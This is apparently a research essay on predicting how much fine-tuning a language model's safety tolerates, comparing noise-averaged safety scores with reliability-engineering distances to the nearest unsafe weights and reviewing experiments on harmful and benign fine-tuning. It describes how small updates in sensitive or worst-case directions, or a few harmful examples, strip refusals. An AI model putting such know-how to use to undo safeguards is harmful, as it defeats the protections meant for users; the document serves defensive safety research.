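Chen and colleagues give an example using Qwen2.5-7B and the AdvBench list of harmful requests. With σ = 0.003, they put the model's noise-averaged safety at 0.9 or more, which corresponds to an index of at least 1.28. The theorem guarantees that the average stays above one half for any update shorter than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. A simpler version, which uses the same maximum slope everywhere, guarantees this only for updates shorter than 0.0030.

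The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so a typical noise vector with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 262. (Chen and colleagues give 250.99, which is the length for exactly seven billion weights.) The model therefore tolerates random changes about 68,000 times as long as the largest change the theorem covers.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far several kinds of training move the weights. The table compares their distances with both lengths.

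| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Multiple of guaranteed distance | Share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 | 18 | 0.03% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 65 | 0.1% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Difference from the base model | 25.98 | 6,800 | 10% |
| Official 1M version | 152.06 | 40,000 | 58% |

All of these changes are longer than the guarantee covers but shorter than the noise, from which Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. That follows only if fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions, but training on AdvBench, which produces the shortest update in the table, moves them in a direction where safety fails quickly.

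More sampling would hardly extend the guarantee. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples and a confidence level of 99%. Even if every sample had been safe, the failure probability could still have been about 1 in 19,000, which limits the index to 3.9 and the guaranteed distance to 0.012. A guarantee covering the longer Alpaca run would need an index above 1,000. The corresponding failure probability has over 200,000 zeros after the decimal point, so no sampling experiment could confirm it.

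Some of the paper's numbers conflict. Its table of distances lists a guaranteed region of 0.01, but with σ = 0.003 and an average of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a score of only 2% at that distance. An appendix gives σ as 0.03. The smaller value fits the other results better, since the model's coding score drops to zero along a random direction at a noise level of 0.006. Even with the larger value, the guaranteed distance would be 0.038, about half the length of the shortest update.

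The guarantee also applies only to the noise-averaged model and does not limit how unsafe the fine-tuned model is without noise. Nearly all the noisy copies are about 262 away from the fine-tuned model, so the average would hardly change if every weight setting within a distance of 100 were unsafe. To get the guarantee, whoever runs the model would have to add fresh Gaussian noise to its weights, which an attacker has no reason to do. Chen and colleagues found that one noisy copy performs about as well as the average of many, which makes the method practical for a cooperative user.

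### A hundred sensitive directions

An idealized example shows how far the two indices can diverge. Suppose a model has a billion weights, but its safety depends on only 100 directions in weight space. The model fails when the part of an update in those directions is longer than 12 noise standard deviations.

The nearest failure is 12 standard deviations away, so the Hasofer–Lind index is 12. The squared length of the 100 components that affect failure is a sum of squared standard normals, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. The model fails when this sum exceeds 12², or 144. The probability of that is about 0.0026, so the generalized index is only 2.8.

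FORM would give a failure probability of Φ(−12), or about 2 × 10⁻³³, which is too low by a factor of about 10³⁰ because it counts only the failures beyond one tangent plane, but this model can fail in every direction within the 100-dimensional subspace. Breitung's correction for curvature can't be used here because its formula divides by zero. The boundary curves around the origin with a radius of 12, so the product of the reliability index and the curvature is exactly 1 in 99 directions.

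A random update in this space is about 31,600 standard deviations long, the square root of a billion. It is safe 99.7% of the time because its component in the sensitive subspace is only about 10 standard deviations long. An update that points straight into the subspace fails once it is longer than 12 standard deviations, so it can do more damage than the random update while being 2,600 times shorter.

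The number of sensitive directions determines how much the indices differ. In the next table, the boundary stays at a distance of 12 and only that number changes.

| Sensitive directions | Hasofer–Lind index | Failure probability | Generalized index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 11.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 10.5 |
| 50 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.0026 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
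| 200 | 12 | 0.999 | −3.1 |

The two indices differ slightly when there is one sensitive direction, because the model can fail when its weights move either way along it. With 200 sensitive directions, almost every noisy copy fails, even though no update shorter than 12 can do any harm.

The smoothing theorem holds in the 100-direction example, but its guarantee is very conservative. It guarantees that the noise-averaged score stays above one half for a move of 2.8 standard deviations in any direction, but the score doesn't fall to one half until a move of about 6.7 into the sensitive subspace. The model without noise fails only at 12, so adding noise makes the model easier to break in this case.

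The two indices get closer as the noise shrinks. If the boundary stays fixed and σ is halved, the Hasofer–Lind index doubles to 24 and the generalized index rises to 17.4. With a tenth of the original noise, they are 120 and 117.5. They agree closely only when the distance to failure is many times the square root of the number of sensitive directions. But failures are then too rare for sampling to measure the generalized index. Even halving the noise lowers the failure probability to around 10⁻⁶⁷.

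### Trace against largest eigenvalue

The same contrast appears whenever the safety loss is approximately quadratic. If an update δ raises the loss by ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, then

average rise under noise = ½σ² tr(F)

distance to the nearest failure = √(2m/λ_max)

As before, m is the largest tolerated rise and λ_max is the largest curvature. The trace tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The first formula holds because independent noise has the same variance in every direction, so each curvature contributes in proportion to its size.

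Springer and colleagues prove a version of the first formula for a random update of fixed length η in n dimensions. The expected rise is η² tr(F)/(2n), plus terms that are negligible when η is small. Setting η to σ√n, the typical length of the noise, gives the first formula.

The trace is easier to estimate than the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. F is the average of each gradient times its transpose, so its trace is the average squared length of the gradients. Finding λ_max requires a search, such as the power iteration that the design-point algorithm performs.

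The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Let σ be 1 and m be 72. Model A has a curvature of 4 in one direction and none elsewhere. Model B, the earlier example, has a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4 | 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 1 |
| Hasofer–Lind index | 6 | 12 |
| Failures under random noise | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 380 |
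| Generalized index | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Model A is much safer against random changes, but an attacker who knows the sensitive direction can break it with an update half the length needed to break B. A developer would therefore choose A when comparing the models by neighborhood average, but B when comparing them by distance.

The ratio tr(F)/λ_max is a rough count of the sensitive directions, with flatter ones counting for less. It is 1 for model A and 100 for model B. When the ratio is large, different noise samples raise the loss by similar amounts. Most noisy copies then fail if the Hasofer–Lind index is less than the square root of the ratio, and most are safe if it is greater. This is why the generalized index in the earlier table crosses zero at about 144 directions.

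The ratio also explains the large gap in the Qwen example. A noise experiment gives information about the trace, but the same trace could come from one very sharp direction or from billions of slightly curved ones. If noise of standard deviation σ raises the average loss exactly to the limit m, the nearest failure is at a distance of σ√(tr(F)/λ_max). The ratio can be anywhere from 1 to n, so the distance ranges from σ to σ√n. For σ = 0.003 and n = 7.6 billion weights, that range is 0.003 to 262.

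Springer and colleagues use the random-update formula as a null model to test against actual fine-tuning. If updates were random, about d/n of their squared length would lie in a sensitive subspace of d dimensions, and fine-tuning on unrelated data should almost never affect safety. They cite several findings that contradict this. In one, removing a specific 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. In another, refusals fell sharply within five training steps on ordinary instruction data.

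Averaging could still be useful if a developer sampled from a load model based on real updates, with covariance matrix C. C^½FC^½ would then replace F, and its ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue may be much smaller. In the earlier two-direction example with uneven updates, the ratio is 1.1, the Hasofer–Lind index is 3.33 and the generalized index is 3.12. Part of the disagreement between published averages and a distance-based index would therefore come from the choice of noise. The two measures could be close if both were based on the same realistic updates and those updates varied mainly in a few directions.

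### Design points in high dimensions

Structural engineers encountered the same geometry in problems with far fewer variables. Schuëller and colleagues (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that methods that work well in low dimensions may become impractical as the number of variables grows, although some Monte Carlo methods still work. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, questioned the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems.

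Chiron (2023) explains their argument in a thesis on problems with 50 or more random inputs. Like the noise vectors above, nearly all standard normal samples in d dimensions lie in a thin ring, about √d from the origin. The design point is usually much closer to the origin, and its surroundings have so little volume that they contribute almost nothing to the failure probability. FORM and SORM fit the failure boundary at the design point, and that fit may be badly wrong in the ring, where most failures occur.

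*The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities* (Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller, 2010) examines how far approximate methods can be trusted as dimension and nonlinearity increase. Chiron cites it for an example of FORM's inaccuracy in large dimensions. Papers proposing new methods now commonly start from this criticism. For example, Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025) repeat it in the introduction to *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures* to justify a method that doesn't use a design point.

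FORM is exact for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, so distance from the ring can't be the whole problem. With such a boundary, a billion variables and an index of 3, the noise vectors that cause failure are about 31,600 standard deviations away from the design point. Their component in the design point's direction is only about 3.3 standard deviations, and it alone determines whether they fail. FORM's error comes from the boundary curving in many directions at once, as in the 100-direction example.

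Other results support this narrower criticism. Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied a method that concentrates its samples around design points. They found it applicable in high dimensions if the samples around each point have nearly the same covariance as the original standard normal variables. *Implications of High-Dimensional Geometry for Structural Reliability Analysis* concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but provides no way to tell how accurate its answer is. We know the soil slope with 200 variables is one such success because Robjanghvad and Youwai checked the design-point result against simulation. A developer would need a similar check before converting a language model's Hasofer–Lind index into a probability.

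Subset simulation is one way to make that check with far fewer samples than direct sampling. As Chiron describes it, the method splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. It first draws random inputs and keeps the 10% with the smallest safety margins. The largest margin in that group becomes the cutoff. The method then generates new samples at or below the cutoff, keeps the worst 10% again, and repeats until the cutoff reaches zero. A failure probability of one in a million takes about six rounds, so 1,000 samples per round would mean testing roughly 6,000 altered models. Direct sampling would take about 100 million for a standard error of 10%, though subset simulation with 6,000 would have a larger error.

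In high dimensions, the method's original algorithm for generating new samples rejects almost every proposed move and repeats the same point, so engineers use modified versions. The samples can also stay in one failure region and miss others, which would make the model look safer than it is.

Broccardo and Royset suggest supplementing the design point with a "mean failure point", where the system typically ends up once it has failed. For a flat boundary, this point lies a little beyond the design point in the same direction. In the 100-direction example, failures are equally likely all the way around a sphere, so there is no single mean failure point. A developer would learn more from the number of sensitive directions than from any one example of failure.

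These criticisms apply only to using the design point to estimate failure probability. The design point is still the smallest update that breaks the model.

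## Which measure better predicts how much fine-tuning a model tolerates?

No published study appears to have computed both measures for the same models and then fine-tuned those models to see which measure predicted better. Indirect evidence suggests that safety averaged over random directions is a poor predictor of how much harmful fine-tuning a model tolerates, though it may be a fair predictor for mild fine-tuning on data similar to the model's original training data. There is also good evidence that the direction of an update matters a great deal, but nobody has measured the distance to the nearest unsafe weights in a range of models and checked whether models with a greater distance tolerate more fine-tuning.

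### VISAGE's test on two models

Peng and colleagues tested VISAGE's predictions on two of the four models they had ranked. They trained all the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 for five passes through 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then measured ASR on 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
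| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Vicuna's correct score is probably 77.37, which leaves LLaMA2 ahead. LLaMA2 had the lower attack success rate each time, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk before fine-tuning.

This is very weak evidence. With two models, a useless score would get the order right half the time. The gap after ten examples is 21 requests out of 520 (4.0 percentage points), just under two standard errors if we treat the requests as independent samples. Repeating the training could change the result by a similar amount. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same experiment, fine-tuning three versions of a Llama model on 100 random benign examples, and they differ by 0.8, 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points.

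The experiment also did not measure how much fine-tuning each model tolerates, because both were already past any sensible failure threshold at the first check. We know only that each tolerates fewer than ten harmful examples at these settings. Peng and colleagues would have had to test the models after each training step to find out which failed first.

Starting ASR predicts the same order as VISAGE, so this pair of models can't show that VISAGE adds any predictive value. Comparing LLaMA2 with LLaMA3 would have been more informative, because LLaMA3 has the higher VISAGE score but also a slightly higher starting ASR (0.38% against 0.19%), so the two measures predict opposite orders. However, Peng and colleagues report no fine-tuning results for LLaMA3.

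The fine-tuning data mattered far more than the model. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones and trained for ten passes, ASR stayed at around 1% or lower in both models. VISAGE gives the same forecast for both datasets because it depends only on the starting model.

### A second pair of models

Data that Bach and colleagues collected in 2026 for another purpose allow a second check. Their VISAGE scores were 78.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 67.7 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so Qwen should tolerate more fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen had the higher ASR with all three methods of choosing examples.

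The order reversed in a longer experiment, in which Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train each model on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. ASR averaged 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for LLaMA over the four stages. Qwen also had the lower average under each of the five alternative training methods they tried on both models, although the gap was under one point when examples were selected at random.

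VISAGE therefore predicted one of the two outcomes correctly. Starting ASR did equally well, since Qwen also began with the lower ASR. The comparison slightly disadvantages VISAGE because the two scores are not on quite the same scale.

### Does resistance to noise carry over to fine-tuning?

A more controlled approach is to make a model more resistant to random weight changes and test whether it then withstands fine-tuning better. Chen and colleagues did this with a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model. At each training step, they added fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, computed the gradient at the noisy weights, and applied it to the weights without noise. This trained the model to work across a range of nearby weight settings instead of only one.

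They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on Alpaca and measured how much each had forgotten by its loss on general web text, where lower is better. The ordinary model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49, and the noise-trained model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. Noise training cut the increase from 0.55 to 0.40, though the noise-trained model started with a slightly higher loss. Neither model had any safety training, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether noise training preserves refusals.

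Chen and colleagues also compared six training methods in shorter runs and reported a "strict correspondence" between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning. The relationship in their numbers is looser. The next table gives the rise in web-text loss under the largest noise they tried, and after fine-tuning on each of three datasets had moved the weights a fixed distance. SAM trains against approximately the worst nearby weights, and continuous dropout adds noise to the model's internal signals.

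| Training method | Noise | Web pages (C4) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.41 | 3.58 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| Dropout, strong | 0.49 | 4.37 | 4.24 | 4.64 |
| Dropout, weak | 1.91 | 7.36 | 8.73 | 8.66 |
| SAM, strong | 1.93 | 5.18 | 2.80 | 2.47 |
| SAM, weak | 3.56 | 5.58 | 5.03 | 5.14 |
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 5.48 | 4.59 | 5.02 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The noise column's rank correlation with the others is 0.60 for web pages and 0.49 for both mathematics and code. Most of the disagreement comes from weak dropout, which made the model more resistant to noise than ordinary training did but much less tolerant of fine-tuning. Without that row, the correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Six models are too few to tell which set of correlations is more accurate.

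Noise did about four times as much damage to the model trained with strong SAM as to the one trained with strong dropout, yet the SAM model forgot much less when fine-tuned on mathematics and code. We would expect this if fine-tuning follows sensitive directions that an average over random noise mostly misses, but this is only one comparison.

The table also undermines Chen and colleagues' claim that noise gives an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. The noise moved the weights 100 times as far as fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning did more damage in every row. At equal distances, then, noise does much less damage than fine-tuning.

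In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. (This is not the Springer who led the 2026 study of alignment collapse.) They found that adding noise of a fixed size to the weights damaged a model's predictions of general text more the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

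Something similar can happen at a more practical size. The researchers compared published intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before instruction tuning, but about 2% worse on several standard tests afterward. They did not see this reversal in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

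These experiments are the best evidence for neighborhood averages as a predictor, because sensitivity to noise and sensitivity to fine-tuning rose together while the model's design stayed the same. But the number of training tokens might affect each separately. To show that noise sensitivity is a useful predictor, researchers would have to compare models with the same amount of pre-training and check whether the noise-resistant ones forget less. The experiments again measured general ability instead of safety.

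The two groups also disagree about what longer training does. Chen and colleagues found that the basin widens during pre-training and suggest that extra training might make a model more robust, while Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that sensitivity grows. The groups used different noise scales and measures of performance, which may explain part of the conflict, but a developer couldn't safely assume either result for a new model.

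### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues also compared how quickly models fail in different directions by moving the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model along random lines and testing general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower. They therefore predict that Mistral is more likely to lose its safety when fine-tuned. Fine-tuning Mistral to check this prediction would be a good test of averages, but they did not do it.

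There is some evidence against their prediction about size. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models had wider basins, and the largest model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning. Yet in the TamperBench experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no harder to break than undefended models a tenth of its size, so a wide basin along random directions apparently does not help much against harmful data.

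Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the worst-case direction, the one in which a change of fixed length did the most damage. Every score in every model collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. This is the closest published experiment to a search for the nearest failure, but it gives only an upper limit on the distance. If they used the same spacing as for random lines, their first step in Qwen2.5-7B was about 44 long, so the boundary could be anywhere between 0 and 44. By comparison, one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by at most 3.14. The experiment also can't rank the models, because they all failed at the first step. The worst-case direction destroyed general knowledge and coding as well, so the resulting models were broken but not necessarily dangerous.

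Actual fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues drew lines from Qwen2.5-7B's starting weights through three fine-tuned versions. An average over random lines would have described the line through Qwen's official fine-tuning fairly well. It would have overestimated the margin along the Alpaca line, where the basin was narrower, and would not have shown how quickly refusals collapsed along the line through harmful training. But all three lines come from one model, and they extend far beyond the points where training stopped. Even the first step on the random-line scale is 14 times as long as the longer Alpaca update. The plots therefore show how safety would change if the weights kept moving in the same direction, which real training may not do.

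These three directions come from finished fine-tuning runs, so they can't be used as forecasts. In an experiment that comes closer to forecasting, Chen and colleagues computed gradients at the starting weights of Qwen2.5-7B for two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and one with hidden security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that training on the flawed code makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Safety failed much sooner along the flawed code's gradient, while general knowledge held up about equally well along both. A developer could make this measurement before any fine-tuning, using only the model and the dataset. The method is promising but almost untested, since its one correct result comes from a single pair of datasets in one model.

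### The overlap score

Springer, Lee and colleagues, who developed the theory of alignment collapse, used the Fisher information matrix to measure how far an update goes in directions that matter for safety. For each weight matrix, they list the changes in a vector v, compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection P, and compute

overlap score = (Pv)ᵀ F (Pv)

where F is the Fisher matrix in the compressed space, estimated from 100 safe replies. The result approximates twice the rise in safety loss under the quadratic formula. An update gets a high score if it is long, if it lies in sensitive directions, or both.

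The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and an automated judge graded the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen averaged 1.24 and Llama averaged 1.11.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
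| 100 random math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca examples have gradients that resemble those of harmful data. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was substantially higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets than for the first three. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign ones, even though the selected examples did about as much damage as the bad advice. Springer, Lee and colleagues suggest that the random projection added too much noise or that Alpaca is too varied.

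The mathematics problems are another difficulty for the overlap score. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, nearly as high as the bad advice did. If their overlap was as low as the researchers describe for benign datasets, the score ranked the datasets by how harmful they look rather than by how much safety the model lost. The paper does not give a correlation between overlap and harmfulness, which would show whether this happened.

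It also lacks an important baseline, the plain length of the update. Doubling an update quadruples its overlap score, so harmful datasets might score higher just because they move the weights farther. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the Fisher matrix contributes.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. The researchers attribute this to LoRA adding new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original model's Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. They also suspect that LoRA requires calculating how the gradient changes during training, which currently takes too much computation.

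Springer, Lee and colleagues present the overlap score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the finished weight changes. A developer could use it to check a fine-tuned model before testing its replies, but not to decide whether to fine-tune. It compares several datasets on one model, while VISAGE compares several models without considering the dataset. In the table, the same Llama weights ended anywhere from 1.38 to 4.51 after full fine-tuning, a spread that no single number for the starting model could predict.

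Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes Fisher-weighted movement during training, gives another indirect test. Bach and colleagues tried it in their four-dataset experiment, where it reduced Qwen's average ASR from 36.7% to 17.4% but LLaMA's only from 44.2% to 40.2%. On a second list of harmful requests, LLaMA's ASR was slightly higher with the penalty (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). This is not strong evidence against distance, because the method's Fisher matrix is meant to protect performance on tasks. A matrix built from refusals might have worked better.

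### Flatter models that still failed

Guo and colleagues' experiment more directly challenges distances computed from curvature. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced ASR to zero. They then fine-tuned the original models and the safer versions on Alpaca.

| Starting model | ASR before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
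|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Starting ASR was a poor forecast. With full fine-tuning, both Qwen models that started at zero ended up less safe than the original.

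The researchers also estimated the Fisher matrix for safety. Extra safety training reduced its largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Under the quadratic formula, where distance to failure is √(2m/λ_max), that should put the failure boundary about ten times farther away. The Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples did slightly better, with an ASR of 59.6% instead of 75.4%, but 100 benign examples still undid most of its refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold larger margin.

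One likely reason is that they measured curvature using gradients on 100 prompts from the safety training data, paired with refusals the model had already learned. A model that has learned those replies well has small gradients on them, and therefore a small estimated eigenvalue, even if its refusals are fragile. Another reason is that the curvature changed during fine-tuning. In one part of the last layer, the largest safety eigenvalue grew by a factor of 11.2, while the corresponding value for science questions grew by a factor of only 1.2. A distance computed from the starting curvature would miss this change, which is a reason to follow the real safety loss out to the boundary instead of extrapolating from the starting point. The result does not favor VISAGE over the Hasofer–Lind index, because an average computed from the starting curvature would miss the change too.

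The full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. After 100 examples, the original Llama model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a larger loss than TamperBench allowed when comparing attacks. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so its loss of safety is better evidence.

### Which measure suits which fine-tuning?

An average over random noise is a reasonable first choice when the developer does further training on familiar kinds of data. It matched the one direction of this kind that Chen and colleagues tested, and it requires no knowledge of future updates. However, the forecast is least useful in this case because the risk is lowest.

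For ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly, the choice of updates probably matters more than whether the measure is an average or a distance. Models are more fragile along the Alpaca direction than along a random one, and 100 examples can break a model that looks very safe. Either measure should improve if it uses real fine-tuning updates, but no one has shown this yet.

In theory, the distance to the nearest failure should better predict how much deliberately harmful fine-tuning a model tolerates, because an attacker will look for weak directions and an average gives them almost no weight. The experiments support this criticism of averages more strongly than they support using the distance instead. Most undefended models fail after so few harmful examples that differences in their margins may have little practical value, although the distance could still help compare defenses.

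LoRA needs a separate forecast from full fine-tuning. Among Guo and colleagues' Qwen models, the order after LoRA training on 100 examples was the exact reverse of the order after full fine-tuning, and it reversed again when LoRA training used 5,000 examples. The differences after 100 LoRA examples were less than five points, so chance may explain some of this. If the reversal is real, no single ranking of the starting models could be right for every method and amount of data. A load model built from LoRA updates could at least produce a separate ranking for LoRA.

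### A fair test

A direct test should compare the two measures with the same load models. VISAGE differs from a realistic Hasofer–Lind index in two ways, since it averages instead of finding the nearest failure and it uses random updates instead of real ones. If the index won, we wouldn't know which difference was responsible. Researchers should therefore compute four scores for each starting model:

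| | Random updates | Real fine-tuning updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Average safety** | Noise average | Average over realistic updates |
| **Nearest failure** | Index with isotropic noise | Index with the covariance of real updates |

Researchers should estimate the real fine-tuning updates from one group of datasets and test the forecasts on another. Otherwise, the realistic scores would have an unfair advantage because they would be built from the same datasets they are tested on. VISAGE could be a fifth score, with failed points counted as zero and the same range used for every model.

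The outcome to predict should be the time to threshold, which is the number of training steps before the safety score S falls to τ. Final ASR is a poor substitute because many models end up near the top of the scale. Researchers should test each model after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, since refusals can disappear within five steps. They should also record how far the weights move, because this can differ greatly between two models trained for the same number of steps.

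Harmfulness can rise and then fall during training, so a model may cross the threshold and later recover. The simplest rule to set in advance is to count the first crossing and report recoveries separately. A model can also appear to fail because the judge mislabels its replies. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its share of harmful replies went from 6.8% to 35.8%, but the second figure probably includes many single-letter replies that the judge mislabeled. A fair test should therefore use at least two judges, check that the replies are coherent, and report general ability alongside safety.

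Some runs will never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would discard the most robust models. Researchers can keep them by looking at pairs of models and counting how often a score correctly predicts which one fails first. If a score is right for a share C of the pairs and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

rank correlation = 2C − 1

so a useless score gets half the pairs right and has a correlation of zero. (This is Kendall's version of the rank correlation.) Researchers should calculate it separately for harmful, ordinary and familiar data, and for full fine-tuning and LoRA, because pooling them could hide opposite rankings.

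Starting ASR and model size should be the baselines. Both take almost no extra work to obtain, and starting ASR has so far done as well as VISAGE on the two pairs of models where we can compare them. A new measure is worth computing only if it improves on a forecast that uses both baselines.

The test would need many more models than anyone has used. By a standard approximation, detecting an ordinary correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models, and telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes about 100 if the two measures are themselves moderately correlated. Versions of the same base model provide less information than independent models, so the sample should include many model families. Using 100 models, six datasets, two training methods and three repeats would require 3,600 fine-tuning runs. Testing each run at ten points, with 520 requests per point, would require about 19 million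 replies.

A smaller study could start with pairs of models that the average over random noise and the distance to failure rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning such a pair is much more informative than fine-tuning two models that every measure ranks the same way. If the two measures are equally accurate once both use real updates, developers should prefer the average, since they can estimate it by sampling, without searching for a design point.

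## Where does the assumption of a smooth failure boundary break down?

The search for a design point needs a limit-state function whose slope leads toward the failure boundary, and the first-order reliability method (FORM) also needs that boundary to be nearly flat around a single nearest point. Language models can violate both conditions. A safety score can be flat almost everywhere, a model can fail on many different requests, and a failing score may mean the model is broken rather than dangerous. The path of fine-tuning can also curve toward directions in which it initially seemed not to move.

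### A score that moves in steps

With 80 test requests, ASR has only 81 possible values, 1.25 points apart. If the failure threshold τ is 80, the model fails once it complies with 16 requests. A small change to the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Using 520 requests shrinks the steps to 0.19 points, but the score is still flat between them.

ASR changes in steps because of the way the model picks words. Suppose the first word of a reply decides whether the model refuses, and let z be the log probability of the most likely refusing word minus that of the most likely complying word. A model that always outputs its most probable word refuses while z is positive and complies once z is negative. As the weights change, z changes smoothly, but the reply switches abruptly where z reaches zero. For a single request, then, the failure boundary can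 be as smooth as a beam's, but ASR is constant on each side of it and so has no slope to follow toward it.

Along a line through weight space, ASR is the share of requests whose z has crossed zero. It rises gradually if the requests switch at different distances and abruptly if most of them switch at about the same distance. Chen and colleagues found a gradual curve for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, even when they scored whole answers as right or wrong, and flat basins with steep walls for larger models. The steepness varies by ability. On one random line, the 7-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 88% at the start to 74% at a noise level of 0.004, 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Its safety, mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change near the start.

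The wording of a model's output can vary within a basin while its behavior stays the same. Chen and colleagues asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database. Every copy refused, though the wording of the replies varied.

They think the choice of score also explains why Peng and colleagues saw general knowledge decline gradually, because they take that group's tests to be based on likelihoods. If so, the same model's performance along the same line could decline gradually or drop abruptly, depending on how researchers score its answers.

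### What a smooth substitute gains and loses

One way to get a smooth score is to let the model choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. The sampling temperature T controls how often it picks a less probable word. If there are only two possible openings, one refusing and one complying, the model complies with probability

1 / (1 + e^(z/T))

and the average of this quantity over all requests is a smooth version of ASR.

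Suppose all 80 requests start with z = 5, and z falls by 1 for each standard deviation that the weights move in the worst direction. The developer allows an ASR of up to 20%. The next table shows where the failure boundary lies under each score and what happens when the search for the design point starts from the original weights.

| Score | Distance to boundary | Slope at the start | Length of first step |
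|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, most probable word | 5 | 0 | undefined |
| Expected ASR, T = 0.1 | 4.86 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 10²⁰ |
| Expected ASR, T = 1 | 3.61 | 0.007 | 29 |
| z itself | 5 | 1 | 5 |

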